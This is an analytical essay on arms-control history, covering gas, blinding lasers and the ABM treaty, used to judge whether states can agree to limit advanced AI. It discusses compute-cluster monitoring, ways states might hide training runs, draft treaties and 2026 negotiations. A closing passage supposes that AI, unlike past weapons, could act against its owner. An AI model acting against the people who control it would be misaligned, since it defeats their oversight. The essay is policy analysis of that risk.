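| Missile defences, 1972 | High | No | No | Few | Yes | Lapsed |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1970s and 1980s | High | No | No agreed rule | Few | Yes | Lapsed |
| Neutron bombs, from 1978 | Modest | Yes | No agreed rule | Few | No | Held |
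| Undetectable fragments, 1980 | Low | Yes | Yes | Many | Yes | Held |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Modest | Yes | Yes | Many | Yes | Held |

The availability of a substitute best distinguishes the successes from the failures. Restraint held in five of the six cases where states had another way to achieve the same purpose, and in none of the five where they did not. The exception was gas shells. In 1899 ordinary shells could do everything generals wanted, but by 1915 armies needed a way out of the trenches, and ordinary shells had failed to provide one.

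Simple rules held in four of six cases and complicated ones in none of three. The number of capable states made little difference, since restraint held in two of the four cases with few such states and three of the seven with many.

The visibility of violations hardly varies within this group, so these cases cannot show whether it matters. Most of the agreements banned the use of a weapon, and soldiers usually notice when an enemy uses one against them. Hidden cheating is a much greater problem when a treaty bans possession, as the Soviet germ weapons programme showed.

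### The rate for weapons that states wanted

Three of the eleven attempts concerned highly valued weapons: submarines, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons. None of these attempts held, compared with five of the other eight.

Chance could account for this gap. Six of the eleven attempts failed or lapsed. If value had no effect, there would still be a 12% probability that all three highly valued weapons fell among those six (20 of 165 possible combinations).

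Regrading a few disputed cases would also change the result. If neutron bombs count as highly valued, because NATO planners had wanted them, restraint held in one of the four highly valued cases and four of the other seven. Submarines could be regraded as less valued, because in 1899 many delegates thought they were useful only for guarding coasts.

The choice of time limit matters even more. If a few decades of restraint are enough, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons both count as successes. The success rates are then nearly the same, at two of three for highly valued weapons and five of eight for the rest.

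History offers very few tests of whether states will give up something they badly want before it hurts anyone. Adding the scientific pauses, the aerosol ban and the 1925 ban on germ weapons does not help much, because only one of these cases, fission research, promised something of comparable importance, and physicists failed to keep it secret. With that case included, the success rates are none of four and nine of fourteen.

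### Value looks different in hindsight

A historian who knows how the world wars were fought would probably rate gas shells, bombs from balloons and the bombing of towns higher. If all three move into the high-value group, restraint held in none of the six high-value cases and in all five of the others.

That would be a perfect split, with a one in 462 chance of occurring if value had no effect. Changing three grades would make weak evidence look like near proof, without changing what governments knew when they made the agreements.

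Using a weapon's military value to explain whether armies used it is circular if the main evidence for that value is whether they used it. For example, writers can explain the use of gas in 1915 by saying that armies expected a great deal from it, and its absence from European battlefields in the Second World War by saying that it had little military value. Both explanations may be true, since armies learned from experience.

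Poison poses a similar difficulty for Watts. It threatened rulers, so by his criterion of disruptiveness it should have been hard to regulate, yet bans on it are ancient and fairly successful. He suggests that poison disrupted politics through assassination but not warfare. This may be correct, but a criterion is less useful for forecasting if he can adjust it after seeing the result. He also says that political circumstances, timing and even personalities may matter more than a weapon's traits, and that one weapon can have some traits that make it easier to regulate and others that make it harder.

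A second problem is that the factors overlap. If military value means what a weapon adds to a state's existing abilities, a weapon with a good substitute has low value almost by definition. Crootof's factors of effectiveness and substitutes therefore partly measure the same thing. Simplicity also depends on value, because governments agree to a total ban more easily when none of them wants to keep the weapon. Three of the five successes have the same entries for substitutes, simplicity, capable states and visibility. Eleven cases are far too few to show how much each factor contributed.

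A treaty can also make a weapon look less useful than it could have become. After a ban, armies stop paying to improve the weapon and train troops to use it, so it stays as clumsy as it was when governments gave it up. Lasers and batteries have become much lighter since the United States cancelled its heavy laser rifle. A modern version might have been considerably more useful, but no army has fielded one, so we don't know by how much. A later observer who sees only the heavy prototype may conclude that the ban gave up nothing useful.

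A ban may also make a weapon seem more horrific. Crootof notes that military manuals now tend not to mention the treaty on biological weapons and instead describe the weapons as unlawful because they strike indiscriminately. She also credits the landmine treaty with strengthening the stigma against mines. In both cases, a trait that supposedly made the ban possible may partly be a result of it.

*How not to stop the killer robots*, by Rosert and Sauer, belongs to a rival school that gives more weight to campaigns. It cites research finding that humanitarian campaigners can change what governments want and win agreements even against the interests of advanced military powers. On this view, a weapon's military value depends partly on arguments between campaigners and officials, so a low rating at the end may reflect a successful campaign. The laser ban offers some support for this view, although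 the campaigners' task was easier because few senior officers thought the laser rifle important.

Records from before the decision, such as budgets, orders and requests from commanders, are the best protection against hindsight bias. For blinding lasers, they show real but limited military interest.

### Did states ever ban a weapon that worked?

A blunt version of the argument about military value is that states ban only useless weapons. Chemical weapons are the usual counterexample, but scholars disagree about how useful they are. Watts thinks gas never gave enough advantage to count as effective, because it mainly terrifies troops or briefly hinders those who are prepared. Crootof thinks it has proven useful. Scharre and Lamberth argue that if military value were all that mattered, far more states would use gas in battle.

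Gas adds little against soldiers with good masks and training, but it can devastate people without them, as Iraq showed in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union had the largest stockpiles and mostly prepared to fight well-equipped enemies. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the old American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some countries with hostile neighbours were less willing to give up the option. Egypt and North Korea never signed the convention, and Israel signed but did not ratify it.

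Gas may still be useful against a modern army. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of fortified positions. Russia denies it.

The ban on chemical weapons disproves the claim that states ban only weapons that don't work, since chemical weapons work and most states have kept the ban. It supports a more careful claim, that the great powers are most willing to ban weapons they would not miss much. However, the ban is not an example of restraint before harm occurred.

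#### The missile defence treaty

Missile defences are harder for the sceptics to explain. In the 1960s both superpowers were developing interceptors to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Both had an obvious reason to want to protect their own people, and no other weapon could do it. Yet in 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which prohibited either from defending its whole territory. The treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one site each.

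A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still make a first strike tempting. Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 warheads, and B also has 100 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. If A launches everything, 900 warheads get through and the defence hardly matters. But if B strikes first and destroys 80% of A's warheads, A has only 200 left to retaliate with, and the interceptors stop half of them. A would see B's defence as preparation for an attack, and would probably build more missiles to overcome it.

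A weapon's military value therefore depends on whether rivals also have it, which a single rating doesn't show. A missile defence might have been very valuable to a country that was the only one to have it. If both countries had one, each might have ended up poorer and no safer, with more missiles aimed at it. Scharre and Lamberth allow for this in their definition of desirability, which weighs a government's wish to keep a weapon against its wish to deny it to rivals.

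Sceptics can reply that the missile defences of 1972 did not work well. The interceptors carried nuclear warheads whose explosions could blind the defenders' own radars, and an attacker could overwhelm them with decoys or missiles carrying several warheads. The United States opened its only site in 1975, to protect missile silos in North Dakota, and shut it within months. The Soviet Union kept its own site around Moscow, which suggests it saw some value in even a limited defence.

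The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had complicated rules, which usually make restraint fragile, but Scharre and Lamberth think such rules are easier to follow when only two countries are involved and the limits apply in peacetime. Each side also monitored the other with its own satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar in Siberia that violated the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

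The treaty bound only two countries, which later became a weakness. By 2001 the American government was less worried about Russia than about a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, which was not a party to the treaty. A small defence might stop those missiles, so the United States withdrew in 2002. The treaty shows that rivals can spend 30 years without something they want when each fears what the other would do with it, but that such a bargain can end when one of them becomes more worried about another country.

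#### Countries that gave up the bomb

Some governments gave up even nuclear weapons, which have the highest value of all. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, and South Korea abandoned a weapons programme in the 1970s. Scharre and Lamberth report that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is credited with containing both countries' nuclear ambitions. But South Korea had American protection, which partly substituted for its own weapons, and South Africa felt safer as the Cold War ended. The five countries that the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons have all kept them.

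### Do treaties work in general?

Case studies of weapons cannot show whether a treaty changed the outcome. In a synthesis published in 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues looked for statistical evidence from treaties of every kind. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that their ten-year project searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to be combined statistically, Poirier told Nautilus, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

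Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable benefit on average, according to Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Some were associated with harm. For example, countries tended to have more child labour after joining the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and then face few consequences for ignoring them.

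Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature of treaty design associated with better results. The team counted a treaty as having enforcement if it provided for specific penalties, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. The team's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, set out the comparison of enforcement mechanisms before the study, so the researchers are less likely to have found the pattern by trying many comparisons. However, the protocol also listed "naming and shaming" as a form of enforcement, which the later definition seems to exclude.

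These results fit some of the weapons record. The Montreal Protocol, one of the most successful environmental treaties, threatened non-members with trade restrictions. Smaller negotiating forums tended to produce larger effects, which agrees with Scharre and Lamberth's preference for few participants. Effects were larger at signing than at later legal stages, and Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating may itself change how governments behave. The United States cancelled its laser rifle eight days before governments adopted the ban.

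But none of the five early weapons restraints that held relied on formal penalties. Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow treaties can explain both patterns. Their work also suggests caution about crediting penalties for the better results, because governments choose which treaties get penalties and may accept them mainly when they already intend to comply. The better results would then partly reflect that intention.

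The synthesis has other limits as evidence about weapons. It excluded treaties between two countries, including the missile defence treaty and the other main agreements between the superpowers. An average near zero can hide individual successes, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may lack rigorous studies. Comparisons between members and non-members also miss any effect on countries that stay outside. Scharre and Lamberth note, for example, that the United States changed its policy on cluster munitions partly because of a treaty it never joined.

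The finding on transparency may not apply to weapons either. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological security and on exports, and drew lessons about both verification and enforcement. A human rights group can often document abuses without a treaty, but a hidden weapons laboratory may escape notice for decades. Governments cannot punish a violation they have not detected, so a ban on a weapon that states badly want and can develop in secret would probably need inspections as well as penalties.

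## Does AI resemble the cases that succeeded?

The most advanced AI resembles several of the weapons that states restrained early in that few countries can build it, and building it takes large facilities that outsiders can see. It differs in ways that seem to matter more, because governments and companies expect large benefits from it, nothing else does the same job, and nobody has defined the dangerous kind in a way that is both clear and likely to last. Narrower limits, such as a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, look more like past successes. No international agreement yet limits how capable an AI system anyone may build.

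### How far the harm has gone

AI has already caused harm. In 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and in 2024 criminals used AI-faked video of company executives to steal about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) cites a database that counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. AI as a whole is therefore at stage 2, limited harm, and restraining it "before harm" can now only mean before large-scale harm.

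An incident count can show that harm has occurred but not how much, because it mixes trivial cases with serious ones and rises when journalists pay more attention. Stage 3 would require many deaths, or comparably severe damage, that would probably not have happened without AI. A model that does something dangerous in a laboratory test shows what AI can do, but the test harms nobody. Expert surveys on extinction risk are evidence of opinion, so they do not count toward any stage.

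Some people might argue that AI has already reached stage 3. UN investigators concluded that people had used Facebook to spread hatred in Myanmar before the mass killings of Rohingya in 2017. Software that learned from users' behaviour chose what many of them saw. It is very hard to say how many of those deaths the software caused.

The grade also depends on what an agreement would restrain. Nobody has built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, so a ban on it would be at stage 0. The same rule put the seabed treaty at stage 0, but that grade is easier to defend for superintelligence, which would be a new technology, than for the treaty, which kept an existing weapon out of a new place.

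A ban on autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without human intervention, would probably come at stage 2. UN experts reported in 2021 that drones capable of this had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, though it is unclear whether the drones chose their own targets.

### AI beside the early successes

Five of the eleven early attempts to restrain weapons held. The table compares them with two possible limits on AI, one very demanding and one modest.

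| Feature | The five that held | A halt to more capable AI | People in charge of nuclear launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of what states give up | Low or modest | High | Low |
| Another way to do the job? | Yes, in all five | Partly, with existing models | Yes, human commanders |
| Clear line? | Yes, in four | Only through a stand-in such as computing power | Fairly |
| Capable states | Few in two cases, many in three | Few | Few |
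| Cheating easy to see? | Mostly, in four | Large computing clusters yes, software no | No |

AI differs from the successful cases most in how much armed forces and companies value it. Scharre and Lamberth noted in 2022 that armed forces saw AI as "game-changing", and warned that this belief could prevent restraint even if it was exaggerated. Companies value AI too, and most of the weapons precedents involved no comparable commercial interest. The ozone treaty did involve commercial interests, but CFCs were a small part of Du Pont's business, whereas AI is nearly the whole business of a company like OpenAI or Anthropic.

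Existing models could serve as a substitute, as dazzlers did when states gave up blinding lasers. Under a halt, companies could keep selling today's AI, which already does a great deal. But they would have to give up the next models, which they are spending heavily to build.

The small number of capable states is an advantage. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, with everyone else further behind. The 1972 missile defence treaty also needed only two countries. But a pause by the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up, according to an estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025.

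The modest limit in the last column already has some support. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government could easily check the other's compliance, because it cannot see what software the other's command centres run. But neither is known to want a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself, so they gave up little by agreeing. The agreement is what Downs and colleagues call shallow cooperation, and it does not restrict AI development.

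### States limited uses of industry, never industry itself

Scharre and Lamberth regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine. They find the closest parallel in the period around 1900, when governments tried to limit submarines, aircraft, poison gas and exploding bullets, all products of the industrial revolution. No government offered to fight without industrial technology altogether. Such a pledge would have been hopeless, because nobody could have said whether it covered a civilian railway that carried troops or a factory that could switch to making shells.

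They argue that a "no AI" rule would be just as vague. People disagree about which software counts as AI, and much of its military use will be routine work such as predicting when an engine needs repair. They conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably impossible but that states may be able to limit particular uses.

The history only partly supports that hope. Of the five attempts before 1914, only the ban on exploding bullets held. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the other limits failed because of how the weapons turned out to work in war, not because diplomats were unable to define a submarine or an aeroplane. A narrow definition therefore makes an agreement possible but does little to protect it once the weapon proves useful.

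Advocates of a halt can fairly reply that they don't propose to ban AI. Scher and colleagues would leave existing models in use and make exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars and medical tools. Their proposal is closer to the Washington treaty of 1922, which capped the size of warships without restricting shipping. But a cap on the largest AI models would hold back their use by scientists, programmers and office workers as well as armies, whereas battleships had no civilian use.

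### The case for monitoring computing clusters

Software is hard to restrict through arms control because compliance is hard to verify. A missile guided by AI can look the same as one without it, and as Scharre and Lamberth observe, a government could let inspectors examine its software and then update it after they left. They suggest restricting things that outsiders can see. To prevent swarms of intelligent drones, for example, states could ban all small armed drones. Cold War treaties similarly limited missiles, which satellites could count, as well as the nuclear warheads that might be inside.

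The visible part of advanced AI is the hardware. Companies train a frontier model for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that need a lot of electricity and cooling. Very few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them. In 2020 the United States was able to cut the Chinese firm Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan because the factories used American equipment. Scharre and Lamberth warn that such controls can push a country to build its own chip industry, which makes later control harder.

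Scher and colleagues base their draft on the amount of calculation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** no one may train a model. Several models from 2025 would have exceeded this limit.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:** American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training in advance.
- **Clusters more powerful than 16 H100s:** owners may run them only in monitored facilities. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

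Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Running at half that speed, they would need about two weeks to reach the inspection threshold. To reach the prohibited one they would need

10²⁴ / (0.8 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

One unmonitored cluster would therefore be of little use to someone trying to cheat. But 256 such chips could finish the same job in three months. They would cost about $8 million at the same price and fit in a large room. Satellites can spot the giant data centres that train frontier models, but they could easily miss a cluster large enough to break the draft's limit. So Scher and colleagues want governments to trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections.

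The limit would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, which is below even the inspection threshold. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods, and would check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. That part resembles the ban on biological weapons much more than the missile treaties, since a few researchers with new ideas are at least as hard to detect as a secret laboratory.

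Most precedents for monitoring come from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War. It finds two major agreements with such requirements in all other arms control: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned.

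### Better monitoring, more secrets

Daley agrees that training clusters are the best thing to monitor for now. He imagines a modest deal in which the United States and China could continue to develop AI but would declare their largest training runs in advance, so that neither surprises the other. Even so, he thinks better monitoring could make a deal harder to reach.

Monitoring a computing cluster could expose secrets, because the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips the cluster has, how they connect and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how fast a country could expand its computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. A rival can use AI to combine such details with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use, and work out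 much more. A government would also have to consider what a rival might learn from the stored data years later, using better AI.

Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a government to release less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the deal use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

In the earlier biological weapons example, country B kept its promise only if inspectors had at least 58% of full access, and country A resisted exploiting what it learned only if inspectors had at most 40%. Suppose A gets better software for analysing evidence, which raises its chance of catching B without any inspectors from 20% to 35%, but also raises the value of the secrets that full access would reveal from 20 points to 30.

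| | Access needed to keep B honest | Access at which A is tempted to exploit it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new software | 58% | 40% | 18 points |
| After it | 49% | 27% | 22 points |

Detection has improved, but the two countries are further from a workable deal. With other numbers, the gap would shrink. When American spy satellites improved around 1970, agreement on missiles became easier because a picture of a silo revealed little else of value. Whether AI monitoring would resemble that case or Daley's loop depends on how well engineers can separate proof of compliance from the other information in the data.

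Daley calls this separation "filterability". For instance, chips might produce a cryptographic certificate that a run stayed within the limit without showing what the run was for. He reports that researchers have reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but he considers it conjecture that the approach would work against a determined state. He identifies a plausible danger but does not measure it, and he still wants governments to start joint tests.

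He adds two warnings that would apply even if the secrets were safe. Detecting a forbidden training run comes too late if someone has already trained and copied the model. And a country that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has no reason to accept monitoring, however good.

### What advocates take from the precedents

Scher and colleagues cite similar earlier agreements for each article of their draft agreement. They cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons as a precedent for a numerical limit, and the Washington treaty, which made navies scrap large warships, as a precedent for a limit below existing levels. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections, and they suggest that it could also accept AI inspections without being a party to the AI agreement.

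This method is sound for showing that governments have accepted each part before, but it is less useful for judging whether the whole would work, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the precedents also worked less well than the citations suggest. The United States did not ratify the 1974 cap until 1990, after long disputes over how to measure explosions, and Scharre and Lamberth do not count the limits on navies among their successes.

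The draft's main precedent for preventing a technology from existing at all is the ban on blinding lasers. Scher and colleagues point out that the ban's wording would not stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident, whereas their own agreement must prevent superintelligence from appearing even once. No large precedent meets that standard. Most scholars still consider the Non-Proliferation Treaty a success, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons.

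Finke asks how an agreement on AI should end. He surveyed the exit terms of eight arms and environmental agreements and found that none specifies when its purpose has been achieved. Most only describe how a dissatisfied country can leave. He recommends a five-year limit on computing power, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or drop it. A country could also leave at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long.

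Finke would drop the right to leave an AI treaty if every country able to build frontier AI had joined, partly because of the Washington treaty's relative success. The Washington treaty is a poor example because any party could end it with two years' notice once its minimum term was up. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended two years later. More discouragingly, the agreements in his survey that limited great powers' warships, missile defences and long-range nuclear missiles have all ended, though no country has formally left the Biological Weapons Convention.

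Shaw and colleagues follow an example set by scientists. In April 2026 they brought more than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI companies to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss gene splicing. The organisers later published seven principles, including human control over the use of nuclear weapons and a duty for AI developers to help anticipate risks. Several leading AI companies and some governments have agreed that meetings need to continue, and a second conference is due in April 2027.

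They chose this route because they think AI is poorly suited to treaties, which work best on objects that inspectors can count. Formal diplomacy has also done little. When members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in 2026, negotiators removed every mention of AI from the draft text and then failed to agree on a final document.

The new meetings resemble Asilomar more in name than in method. Biologists paused their riskiest experiments before they met in 1975, and the main American funder of their research soon turned their advice into rules. The 2026 principles came with no pause and no body to enforce them. They also concern the use of AI in nuclear and biological matters, so a company could follow all seven and still build superintelligence.

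### Attempts under way in late 2026

The oldest negotiations concern autonomous weapons, which governments have discussed for more than ten years under the convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a majority wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported this or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia objected. The American delegation preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient.

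*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a report in a newsletter that favours a treaty, describes how the text weakened. Early in the week, most delegations backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday afternoon the text proposed a "framework protocol", and that night the treaty's supporters settled for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by 3:30 a.m. delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted "prohibitions and restrictions".

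Experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it legally binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome.

The United States also opposed the laser ban at first, but it dropped its opposition in 1995, before its army had received the weapon. By contrast, campaigners say that armies already use AI to help select targets in war. Supporters of a ban could write their own treaty outside the convention, as they did with landmines, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out again.

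The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is an agreement between the American government and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Its main elements are internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

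On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was also considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. The accord is not yet an example of restraint because the companies have not promised to refrain from building anything, though audits may well make AI safer.

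Britain's Manchester Compact is only a proposal. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that Britain would seek it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He wants it to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

| Attempt | International? | Does it bind anyone? | State of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons talks | Yes | No | Experts will draft an instrument by the end of 2028 |
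| White House accord | No | No | Six companies have signed, with first steps due by 31 December 2026 |
| Manchester Compact | It would be | No | Britain will seek support in 2027 |

Some national and European laws bind AI developers, but these are rules that governments impose on companies, not agreements in which rival states give something up.

### A worked forecast

The claim that states will coordinate in time combines four claims, and a forecast is clearer if it takes them separately. Let "in time" mean before AI causes large-scale harm. Then:

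1. **Agreement.** The United States, China and the other states that matter agree in time to limit the development of dangerous AI.
2. **Adequate scope.** The limits cover the systems, companies and research that could cause the harm.
3. **Compliance.** The parties keep to the limits closely enough for them to work.
4. **Durability.** The limits last as long as the danger does.

The chance that all four come true is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. The table gives illustrative chances for three reference classes. These are judgements informed by the cases, not measurements.

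| Step | If AI is like blinding lasers | If AI is like missile defences | If AI is like CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| Adequate scope, given agreement | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Compliance, given both | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Durability, given all three | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| **All four** | **30%** | **4%** | **45%** |

The middle column starts at 30% because states reached agreement in only one of the three early attempts to limit a highly valued weapon. Its figure for durability is 50% because a treaty lasted 30 years and then ended. The figures for scope are the least certain, because few earlier agreements had to cover every capable actor to work.

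The final figures differ more than tenfold, so the choice of reference class matters more than most details of the history. Missile defences are the best match for a halt to advanced AI, since both superpowers wanted them and they had no substitute. The laser column fits a ban on a narrow use of AI that armies could do without.

AI would resemble the CFC case only if governments came to see AI differently. American officials believed that protecting the ozone layer would benefit the United States even if no other country acted. A government would be in a similar position if it became convinced that superintelligence would kill its own citizens no matter who built it. Scher and colleagues believe it would, but they wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

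A clear warning could change that. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a limited disaster that convinces governments in time, after which the CFC column applies, and that otherwise the missile defence column does. The overall chance of success is then

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 4% ≈ 16%.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can make almost anything look unlikely, particularly if a forecaster forgets that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Rivals that had signed an AI treaty requiring sacrifices would probably be frightened, and so might agree to broader limits and comply with them better. If that raised the last three figures in the missile defence column to 60%, 85% and 70%, the result would be 11% instead of 4%. Governments can also try again after a failure, as they did with landmines, though a fast-moving technology leaves less time for this.

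By the same arithmetic, someone who is 90% sure that states will coordinate in time must give the four steps an average probability of more than 97%. Nothing in the history of restraint supports probabilities that high for a technology that states badly want.

### Must coordination fail?

Being confident of failure also requires extreme estimates. To put the chance of success below 1%, a forecaster must give the four steps an average chance of less than about 32% each, or judge one of them nearly impossible.

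None of the four early attempts to restrain something of great value has lasted. These were the restraints on submarines, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons, and the secrecy of fission research. This gives some support to pessimism, but four cases are weak evidence. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all four would still fail about 6% of the time. The 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 53%.

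Two of those four failures were also partial, since the restraints on missile defences and anti-satellite tests each lasted more than twenty years. A much shorter restraint might satisfy people who want a pause while researchers learn to make AI safe, but it would not satisfy those who think the danger is permanent.

Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can do harmless or harmful work. This is a strong objection to policing how people use AI, but a weaker one to limits on training, which would rely on counting chips. Their other main argument is that China would cheat. Even if its government did so whenever it could, the effect would depend on how much it could hide and for how long.

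The failure in Geneva is better evidence for the pessimists, because it is recent and concerns AI itself. It shows that two major powers will not accept binding limits on a weapon that armies have begun to use. But neither government expected to lose control of that weapon. No past case shows how rivals behave when both expect to lose control, because none of the weapons they negotiated over could have acted against its owner.
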